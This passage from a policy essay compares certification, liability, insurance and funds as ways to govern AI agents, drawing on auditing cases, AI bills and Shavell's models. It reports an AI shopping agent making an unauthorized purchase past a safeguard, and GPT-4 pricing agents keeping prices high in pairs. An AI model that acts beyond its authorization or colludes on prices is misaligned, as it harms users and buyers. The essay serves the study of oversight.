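Suppose two shops sell the same product, and competition would bring its price to $10. Each shop's agent charges $14 in its first week, then each week charges whatever its rival charged the week before. A certifier tests each agent for 50 weeks against a simulated rival that always charges $10, and fails any agent whose average price is above $10.50. Each agent charges $14 once and $10 for the other 49 weeks, an average of $10.08, so both pass.

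When the two certified agents meet, both charge $14 in the first week. Each then matches the other's price, so it stays at $14. If the shops together sell 1,000 units a week, buyers overpay by $4,000 a week.

Inspecting either agent more closely would not help, because matching a rival's price is ordinary and lawful, and the same two agents would have stayed at $10 if they had started there. This is the composition problem, in which a group of agents can lack a property that every member has. The GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments, for example, priced sensibly alone but kept prices high in pairs.

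Certifying agents one at a time works when their harms add up. In the ten-deployer example, a restrained agent adds nothing to outsiders' losses, so ten restrained agents also add nothing. If each certified agent still added a small amount, the certifier could limit the total by limiting the number of agents. Certifying agents one at a time doesn't work in the pricing and chain cases, where the harm depends on how agents respond to or interpret one another.

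### Testing a population

Testing the two shops' agents together would reveal the problem, but the certifier would have to state which mix of agents it had tested. A certificate might cover markets of two to four sellers that use any of three named agents, and would not apply outside those limits.

One test run would not be enough to certify a group of agents, because the result can depend on a starting price or on chance. If the group fails in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that 20 runs will include no failures. A certifier needs 149 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%.

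The pass mark must apply to the group's result, such as the average market price or the share of orders that a service fails to process. A simulation has an advantage over an ambient charge, because a tester who chooses the simulated costs and demand can calculate the competitive price exactly. But the real market's costs and demand may differ from the simulated ones.

A pass may stop being valid when the mix changes. Suppose a third shop in the simulated market always charges $10, and the two agents match their cheapest rival. Both drop to $10 in the second week and the group passes. If the third shop later closes and the other two restart their agents, the price goes to $14 and stays there, even though no one has altered either agent.

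A new test is also needed when a popular model is updated. Certification can itself change which agents are in the market. If only one pricing agent passes, every seller may buy it, and the market will then contain only copies of that agent. A certifier should test how those copies behave together, even if no such market exists yet.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on private certifiers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to choose and pay an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers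 remeasure a random sample of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

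Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But the logic is the same as for any other penalty. Let *V* be the future income an auditor loses by giving a client a bad report, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false report and *P* the penalty for it. The auditor has reason to be honest if

*q · P ≥ V*

If a client pays an auditor $100,000 a year for five years and one false report in ten comes to light, the penalty must be at least $5 million to deter false reporting. Assigning auditors at random removes most of *V*, the value of keeping the client, because the plant no longer decides whom to hire next year. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. Remeasuring what auditors report raises *q*, the chance that a false report is discovered.

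The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows what can happen when *q* is low. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. EU law required a private certifier's approval, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before them. The certifier did not test the implants or check PIP's business records. By the time French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

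TÜV Rheinland has said that PIP deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. Swapping an agent is easier than swapping the silicone in an implant, so a certifier of agents would need some way to confirm that the version a deployer runs is the one that passed.

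The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated the Boeing 737 MAX, but it let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work reported signs of undue pressure. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down. Late in development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, and some FAA officials who had reviewed the weaker version did not learn of the change. A faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS before each of two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which together killed 346 people.

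An international panel of aviation regulators found that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The case illustrates both the composition problem and the need to retest after changes, even though one company built the whole plane and could have tested everything together. Certifiers of agents from competing companies would start with far less information. Even so, the EU's AI Act will let developers certify their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

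### Certificates and registries for AI

AIUC-1 is one of the few standards that AI companies can already use. It is voluntary, but the insurer AIUC requires its clients to meet it. The version published in 2025 combined an independent audit with technical tests at least every three months. The tests covered problems such as harmful or invented answers, weak resistance to attacks and unsafe use of tools. Frequent testing suits products that change often, but these tests don't cover how one company's agent behaves among other companies' agents.

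California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), enacted on September 9, 2026, directs a state agency to designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations, but developers and deployers do not have to hire them. The agency must publish the criteria by January 1, 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

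The legal protection that SB 813 offered for certification shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as giving civil immunity for harm from certified AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists an early provision that would have had courts presume the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That is a better rule for emergent harm, because immunity could have protected a developer whose agent passed when tested alone and then injured someone in combination with other agents.

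SB 813 does not require verifiers to test agents together, though the agency could add this to its criteria. Other states have done less. Fathom (2026), which promotes this kind of framework, reports that Virginia ordered a study of a similar one in April and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program.

The draft Great American AI Act in Congress would require large developers to submit to audits and hire licensed verification organizations, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. These organizations would judge whether developers were adequately controlling catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In July, the sponsors introduced this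 part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of scrutiny. A developer of powerful models with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety plan. A developer of such models with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough and report at least every six months. Developers could release models without waiting for approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

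The bill mostly leaves out interactions between deployers' agents. It covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. If thousands of agents each played a small part, their developers could argue that no model contributed materially. The bill places no duties on ordinary deployers. The Great American AI Act draft would leave states free to regulate how companies deploy and use AI, so a state could still require deployers to be certified.

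Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), deals with agents directly, but only those that act for users on large online platforms. A company offering such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agents could use the access that the bill guarantees. The FTC could accept the company's own statement that it complies, and would have 180 days to evaluate the registration or leave that to a recognized certifier. Certification would create a presumption that the company had met its duties to users, and the FTC could remove companies that broke those duties.

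Those duties include protecting users' data, keeping records and not passing a user's authority to another company's agent without specific permission. The last duty could prevent some harm in the chain case. The draft includes no test of how agents behave together, but it lets platforms limit how many requests an agent sends and charge for the excess. The fee must be proportional to the platform's own cost and risk, so it could reduce overloads but wouldn't make deployers pay for outsiders' losses. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization.

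Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, provide an economic argument for a similar arrangement. If a platform can exclude any agent, developers hesitate to adapt their agents to it. If users can bring any agent they like, developers spend too little on protecting everyone else. Under "certified delegation," a platform must accept an agent that meets a published standard and may refuse one that doesn't. In the model, an agent's risk *K* falls as its developer's investment *i* rises:

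*K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ · i)*

To bring the risk down to a standard *K̄*, the developer must therefore invest at least

*i = (ρ₀ / K̄ − 1) / ρ₁*

The paper sets *ρ₀* at 0.15 and *ρ₁* at 2, so an investment of 0.5 halves the initial risk and an investment of 2 cuts it to a fifth. In a simulation, society lost 19.5% of the best possible outcome when platforms decided, 17.5% when users decided and 9.5% under certified delegation. Zhang and Xu chose the values to show how the model works, not to estimate effects in any real market.

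The formula contains only the developer's own investment. For emergent harm, a developer might be unable to meet the standard alone, however much it invests.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Must agents pass before deployment? | Tests agents together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | In use | No, unless a customer or insurer insists | No |
| California's SB 813 | Law, criteria due by 2028 | No | Not required |
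| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No, and it covers only large developers | No |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill | They must register to get guaranteed platform access | No |
| Certified delegation | Academic proposal | Only to get guaranteed platform access | No |

### Delay, capture and barriers to entry

If approval takes six months and a developer updates its model every three, each agent will be two versions out of date by the time it reaches the market. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting manufacturers submit a plan for future changes and, once it is approved, make those changes without applying again. This would help less with emergent harm, because an update to a rival's agent can invalidate a test even if the certified agent stays the same.

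A regulator or operator could instead approve agents in stages. The operator of an ordering service might give a new agent a small quota of requests and raise it if the service remained stable. The deployer could start earning at once, and the operator would learn how the agent behaved alongside the other agents using the service. Staged approval would also limit the agent's activity, which a simple pass does not. It suits the overload case better than the pricing case, because high prices may take months to develop and may go unnoticed.

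Capture is the danger that a regulator or certifier ends up serving the companies it is supposed to check. SB 813 lets a company pay its verifier at market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly audits. This rule prevents the crudest form of pressure, but a company can still hire a more agreeable auditor next time. The AI AGENT Act draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single company. But a certifier with three equal clients would satisfy that rule and could still lose a third of its income if it failed one of them and that client left.

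The FRONTIER Act would do more to help catch bad verifiers. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and the government could order a new assessment to check their findings or revoke their licenses. But the bill would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade cautious firms to enter a new business, but it removes much of the penalty for careless work. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would be a stronger protection, but none of the three measures requires it.

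The software industry group BSA opposed SB 813 as premature and said it did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent and credible. According to Xinhua, BSA also warned that separate state rules would fragment the market. OpenAI, however, supported both California laws. SB 813 partly addresses the concern about fragmentation by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. The concern about competence is harder to dismiss because there is no established method for testing populations of agents.

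Certification can also protect large companies from competition. An audit that costs $50,000 a year adds $50 per agent for a deployer with 1,000 agents and $25,000 per agent for a deployer with two. Zhang and Xu warn that an expensive or opaque standard can become a barrier to entry, and recommend published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right to appeal. But certification can open a market too. The *AI AGENT Act*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, presents guaranteed access to platforms as a way for startups to compete with the largest technology companies.

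Population tests also tend to put the burden of restraint on whoever arrives last. Suppose a service can handle at most five unrestrained agents and already has five. A sixth would bring the service down, so the sixth deployer's agent fails the test. Restraining that agent would cost its deployer 6, while restraining any of the existing agents would cost its deployer only 1. It would be cheapest for one of the existing deployers to restrain its agent, but a rule that tests only newcomers makes the sixth deployer spend 6 or stay out. The operator could avoid this by retesting every agent when the mix changes and letting the newcomer pay an existing deployer to restrain its agent.

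## Which mechanism suits which harm?

A certifier has to test every agent, including the many that would never have hurt anyone. Courts act only after harm occurs, but the threat of a lawsuit deters only deployers that expect to face one and could pay if they lost. Shavell's 1984 article uses this trade-off to build a test for choosing between liability and regulation.

### Four questions

The choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits the case of a person cutting down a tree in their own yard, an example from Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). The owner knows better than any official whether the tree might hit the neighbor's garage, can probably pay for a garage, and is easy to identify.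 Regulation suits a factory whose fumes may cause lung cancer. A sick worker may never learn whether the factory caused the illness, the claims could exceed the company's assets, and government medical experts may understand the danger better than the company does.

In Shavell's model, a party that would cause harm *h* has assets *y* and faces a lawsuit with probability *q*. Under liability, it chooses the spending on care *x* that minimizes

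*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x) · h*. A party takes too little care if it might not be sued for the harm (*q* < 1) or if its assets are worth less than the harm (*y* < *h*). Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could cause (*h*), so it must require the same care from everyone.

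Shavell gives an example in which each party would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest parties and too little for the most dangerous. Liability does better than this standard if every party has $70,000 and faces a 65% chance of a lawsuit, but worse if every party has $60,000 and faces a 50% chance.

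### Applying the test to agents

In the ten-deployer example, restraint costs 4 and prevents 10 in harm, so a deployer restrains its agent only if it expects to pay for more than 40% of the harm the agent adds. The share it expects to pay is the chance that a claim succeeds, times the fraction of the added harm that appears in its bill, times the fraction of that bill it can pay. The table uses rough guesses for all three.

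| Harm | Chance a claim succeeds | Part of the bill it can pay | Part of the added harm in its bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe work by one team | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Overload case, ten deployers | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Pricing case, four sellers | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Chain case | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |

Liability is the natural choice when a hospital's team of agents misses cases of sepsis. The patients know which hospital treated them, although some families will never learn that a program was at fault. The hospital is also better informed than a regulator, because it can test the whole team and knows how it uses the team's results.

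In the overload case, most claims fail because the losses are purely financial, and a successful claim would be split ten ways. The service's operator sees the total load, while each deployer knows what its own requests are worth. A cap with tradable shares uses both kinds of knowledge.

Sellers in the pricing case can usually pay, because they receive most of what buyers lose. But without an agreement among the sellers, buyers have no claim. Each seller knows its own costs, but only someone who tests the agents together can see how they will behave as a group, which favors joint tests and outside enforcement.

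The chain case is close. A customer can usually sue under a contract, but the table assumes that the seller recovers half the loss from another company. If the seller had to bear the whole loss, the result would be 72%, above 40%. Message formats differ so much between trades that companies probably know better than a regulator what could go wrong.

The cost of running each system also differs. If inspecting a deployer costs $1,000 a year and a lawsuit costs $100,000, liability is cheaper as long as victims sue fewer than one deployer in a hundred each year. That seems likely in the chain case. In the overload case, the operator already counts requests, so a cap costs very little to enforce. In the pricing case, the harm occurs with every sale, so liability no longer saves money by being needed only occasionally.

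### One deployer or many

Shavell's four questions leave out the table's third number, the share of the harm a deployer adds that it pays for. He can omit it because in his model each party's accidents depend only on its own care. The share is 100% for harm within one team but 10% when ten deployers split a loss equally, so in that second case liability would fail even if every victim sued and every deployer could pay.

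One solution is to make a single party liable for the whole loss. If the operator of the ordering service had to compensate outsiders for outages, it would have a reason to choose its cap carefully and to charge deployers for risky agents. This would require a change in the law on financial loss, and the operator would need enough assets or insurance to cover the claims. It would not help in the pricing case, because nobody should be in charge of every seller's prices.

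The choice of defendant also matters inside one company's operations. Pommey (2026) studied firms in which one party hires another to prevent accidents, and shows that how a regulator divides penalties between them matters if they may be unable to pay. This is an exception to the standard theorem that the division makes no difference. In such cases, the regulator should sometimes penalize only the party that did the hiring. This supports holding a deployer responsible when it has a contractor with few assets run its agents.

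When harm is spread thinly over many people, a tax may work better than lawsuits. Weil told AXRP that liability is well suited to concentrated harm, such as a car crash, but that he might prefer a tax for pollution. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for harm that never leads to a lawsuit. If an agent adds 10 in harm and lawsuits make its deployer pay 3, a fee of 7 on each unrestrained agent would make up the rest. Unlike an ambient charge, this fee requires knowing which agents are restrained.

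### Using regulation and liability together

Regulation can set a minimum while liability gives the most dangerous parties a reason to do more. In Shavell's example, if every party has $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best minimum spending requirement falls from $86.12 to $70. This requirement affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of liability already makes the others spend more than $70.

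Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason for combining the two, which is that companies don't know how much care a court will expect. An earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), uses genetic engineering as an example of a technology too new for anyone to know the standard. In their model, a company minimizes

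*C(x) + R(x) · A(x)*

where *C(x)* is the cost of care, *A(x)* the expected harm and *R(x)* the chance that a court finds the company careless. More care reduces both *A* and *R*. If courts are very unpredictable, a little more care hardly changes *R*, so the company takes too little. If they are almost predictable, a little more care lowers *R* a lot, so the company takes slightly too much.

Suppose the manufacturer in the counterfeit example thinks a court has a 70% chance of requiring no checks, a 15% chance of requiring it to check a sample and a 15% chance of requiring it to check everything. If it checks nothing, it expects to pay 30% of the expected harm of 10, or 3. If it checks a sample, it spends 3 on checking and expects to pay 15% of the remaining expected harm of 4, for a total of 3.6. It therefore checks nothing, and each agent costs society 10, compared with 7 if it had checked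 a sample.

Now suppose regulators require a filter that costs 1 and leaves an expected harm of 8. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the manufacturer rules out any legal standard below this minimum and raises the probability of the others in proportion. It then thinks a court is equally likely to require checking a sample or checking everything. Its expected cost is 9 if it uses only the filter, 5 if it checks a sample, and 8 if it checks everything. It therefore checks a sample, which is best for society, even though regulators require only the filter. This is why Kolstad and colleagues recommend a minimum below the ideal level of care.

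The result depends on that assumption. If the courts that would have accepted no checks now accept the filter, the filter alone costs the manufacturer 1 plus 30% of 8, or 3.4. That is still less than 3.6, so the manufacturer does only the minimum, and each agent costs society 9. A regulator should therefore state that its rule is a minimum, not a definition of reasonable care.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) identifies a gap in the proof and shows that mild extra assumptions close it. *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) raises the more basic objection that the regulator in the model could require the ideal level of care, so the model doesn't explain why anyone needs liability.

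Schmitz's own explanation is that some injurers are richer than others. Suppose that, without care, three-quarters of agents would cause 5 in harm and the rest would cause 20, and only the deployer knows which kind an agent is. Basic care costs 2 and prevents 60% of an agent's harm, while full care costs 6 and prevents all of it. Half the deployers can pay for any harm, and the other half have no assets.

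| Policy | Cost per deployer that can pay | Cost per deployer that cannot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 4.5 | 8.75 | 6.6 |
| Basic care required | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Both | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The rule makes deployers without assets take basic care, and liability makes those with assets take full care with their dangerous agents. Schmitz finds that if all injurers had the same wealth, using both would never beat using the better one alone, provided courts raised damages to make up for victims who don't sue. *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit* similarly argues for using both when some injurers are more likely than others to escape a lawsuit. Deployers would differ in this way if some kept good logs and others hid behind shared accounts.

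Schmitz notes that a regulator could instead apply the standard only to poor injurers, though that might be unfair. A marketplace could do something similar more acceptably by letting each deployer either prove that it can pay or use a certified agent. But Schmitz also assumes that one injurer's risk doesn't depend on what the others do. The argument for combining the two therefore supports using both for each deployer's own mistakes, but offers little support for using both for overloads or high prices.

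### Should compliance be a defense in court?

A deployer that meets every official standard may still cause harm, and will argue that it should owe nothing. American law has generally treated such standards as minimums that do not protect a company from lawsuits. Shavell's example shows why this makes sense. If spending the required $70 were a complete defense, every party would spend exactly $70. The regulator would have to raise the standard to $86.12, and even then the most dangerous parties would no longer take the extra care that liability had produced. Weil wants any law that regulates AI to explicitly preserve liability.

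Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, argue the opposite for medical products. If the FDA already requires more safety than lawsuits would produce, liability adds no safety and works like a tax, so fewer patients get the product. The two systems can also conflict, because the FDA can forbid a manufacturer from adding a warning to a drug's label and a court may still hold the manufacturer liable for omitting it.

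The US Supreme Court has treated medical devices and drugs differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a claim over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved the label. The Department of Justice explained in its *Riegel* brief that the maker of such a device needs the FDA's approval for any change that affects safety. The maker therefore can't simply do what a jury thinks it should have done. Members of Congress introduced three bills to reverse *Riegel*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

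In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that approvals for high-risk categories of devices increased after the ruling, relative to a comparison group. Approvals alone can't show whether immunity brought useful devices to patients or encouraged makers to sell more dangerous ones.

For AI agents, a complete defense would be premature. The FDA's review of a new drug usually includes trials on more than a thousand patients, but there is no established way yet to test how agents from many companies behave together. If such tests improve, a narrower defense might become reasonable. It should cover only the harm tested and the mix of agents that took part. A deployer whose certificate was based on ten agents using a service should not be able to rely on it after adding fifty more.

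### Immunity in exchange for audits

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares liability with two alternatives. The "carrot" protects companies from liability if they accept audits or publish safety information. The "net" compensates victims regardless of who was at fault.

Haykel's examples of a carrot include an early version of California's SB 813, which offered certified developers a defense against injury and property claims. The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish details such as a system's training data, limitations and known failures. The professionals would be responsible for any resulting mistakes, so the bill would also act as a stick for some deployers.

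Haykel doubts that audits are reliable enough to justify full immunity. New AI capabilities can make an audit obsolete within weeks, and a state attorney general may lack the expertise to notice that an auditor's methods are out of date. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator bought $31.43 worth of groceries without the user's permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases. Since participation is voluntary, the most careless developers may also stay out.

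A smaller reward could preserve some deterrence. Haykel's suggestions include capping the damages that a certified company owes. In the counterfeit example, checking a sample pays only if the manufacturer owes more than $50,000 per closure. A cap below that amount would remove the reason to check, unless the audit required checking.

Haykel also suggests granting immunity only against claims by customers who agreed to use a certified agent, so strangers could still sue. This suits emergent harm better because most of its victims are strangers. But immunity does little for a deployer that wouldn't be liable anyway. In the overload and pricing cases, the law would have to make deployers liable before it could offer them immunity in return for an audit.

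### Compensation without fault

The best-known American no-fault fund pays people injured by vaccines. After two large trial verdicts in 1984, an article from the Cato Institute warned that lawsuits might make some vaccines unavailable. Philipson and colleagues cite an estimate that liability accounted for up to 90% of the price of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. In 1988, the federal government sharply reduced manufacturers' liability and began compensating victims from a tax on vaccines. Haykel reports that the program has paid more than $4 billion.

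Philipson and colleagues found that vaccine prices then fell, and they found no evidence that vaccines became less safe. But the FDA was still reviewing every vaccine. If an AI fund replaced liability and there were no comparable regulator, it might not have the same result.

A fund suits emergent harm because victims would only have to prove a loss of a kind the fund covers, such as orders that failed during an outage. They wouldn't have to show whose agents caused the loss. But in the pricing case, working out the loss would still require knowing what buyers would have paid under competition.

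How deployers pay into the fund determines whether they take care. If all ten deployers contributed equally, they would have as little reason to restrain their agents as they do when they split damages equally. Charging 10 for each unrestrained agent would lead all ten to restrain their agents, but the fund would have to check which agents were restrained. If membership were voluntary, careful deployers might leave to avoid paying for careless ones.

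A fund or no-fault insurance can compensate victims without entirely replacing liability. Haykel points to the federal oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then seek the money from whoever caused the spill, and to no-fault car insurance, which leaves people free to sue over severe injuries. An AI fund would need much better data on how often agents cause harm. Haykel suggests starting with narrow trials, such as one covering unauthorized transactions by financial agents. Trout adds that insurers are most likely to make companies safer when the law assigns liability regardless of fault or concentrates it on one party.

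### The five mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Care level | Activity level | Need for tracing | Inability to pay | Speed of adaptation | Reach over cross-deployer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strong for a single injurer | Strong for a single injurer | High | Fails | Fast | Weak if deployers split the loss |
| Mandatory design constraint | Up to the required level | Only if it caps the total | None | Works | Fast for an operator, slow for a legislature | Strong for overloads, weak for prices |
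| Insurance | Good if insurers verify precautions | Good if premiums rise with use | Same as the liability it covers | Works if compulsory | Moderate | Weak unless one insurer covers everyone |
| Compliance-by-design duty | As good as the inspections | Weak | None | Partly works | Fast | Weak without shared records or tests |
| Ex ante certification | Up to the pass mark | Weak unless it limits copies | None | Works | Slow | Good only if it tests agents together |

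**Care level.** When a single deployer is strictly liable and can pay for the harm, it has reason to take every precaution worth its cost. An insurer can pass on the same incentive if it verifies the deployer's precautions. A constraint or certificate gives deployers no reason to do more than it requires. Under a compliance duty, a deployer can get by with paperwork alone unless inspectors check what its agents do.

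**Activity level.** A strictly liable deployer pays for the expected harm of each extra agent, and a premium that rises with use has a similar effect. Limits stop a deployer from adding more agents only if they apply to the whole service rather than to each agent. Compliance duties and certificates usually cover how an agent works, not how many copies run.

Lawsuits and liability insurance depend on tracing harm to particular deployers. Victims who sue must at least identify the deployers involved, and a court can divide the loss well only if it knows which of them took care. Liability insurance pays only once the insured deployer is liable. Regulators can enforce the other three mechanisms before any harm occurs, so those mechanisms need not wait for harm to be traced.

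**Inability to pay.** Damages don't deter a deployer that has no assets to lose, but compulsory insurance makes a solvent insurer responsible for paying them. An operator can block an agent that exceeds its limit or lacks a certificate, regardless of the deployer's assets. Fines for breaking a compliance duty don't deter a deployer without assets either, but a regulator can also order it to stop.

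The mechanisms adapt to new risks at different speeds. Deployers under strict liability or a compliance duty can change their precautions as soon as they discover a new risk. Insurers usually have to wait until a policy is renewed to respond. An operator can change a request limit in a day, but a legislature may need years to do the same. Certification is slowest because a new version of one agent may require retesting the whole group.

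When harm arises between different deployers' agents, strict liability gives each deployer only a weak incentive to prevent it if many split the loss, and competing insurers pass that weak incentive on to the deployers they cover. A cap works for overloads because the operator can measure total requests, but competition between sellers has no similar quantity to cap. A deployer that honestly assesses its own agent can still miss problems that arise when that agent interacts with others. Certifiers can find such problems by testing agents together, but somebody must then decide which deployers have to change their agents.
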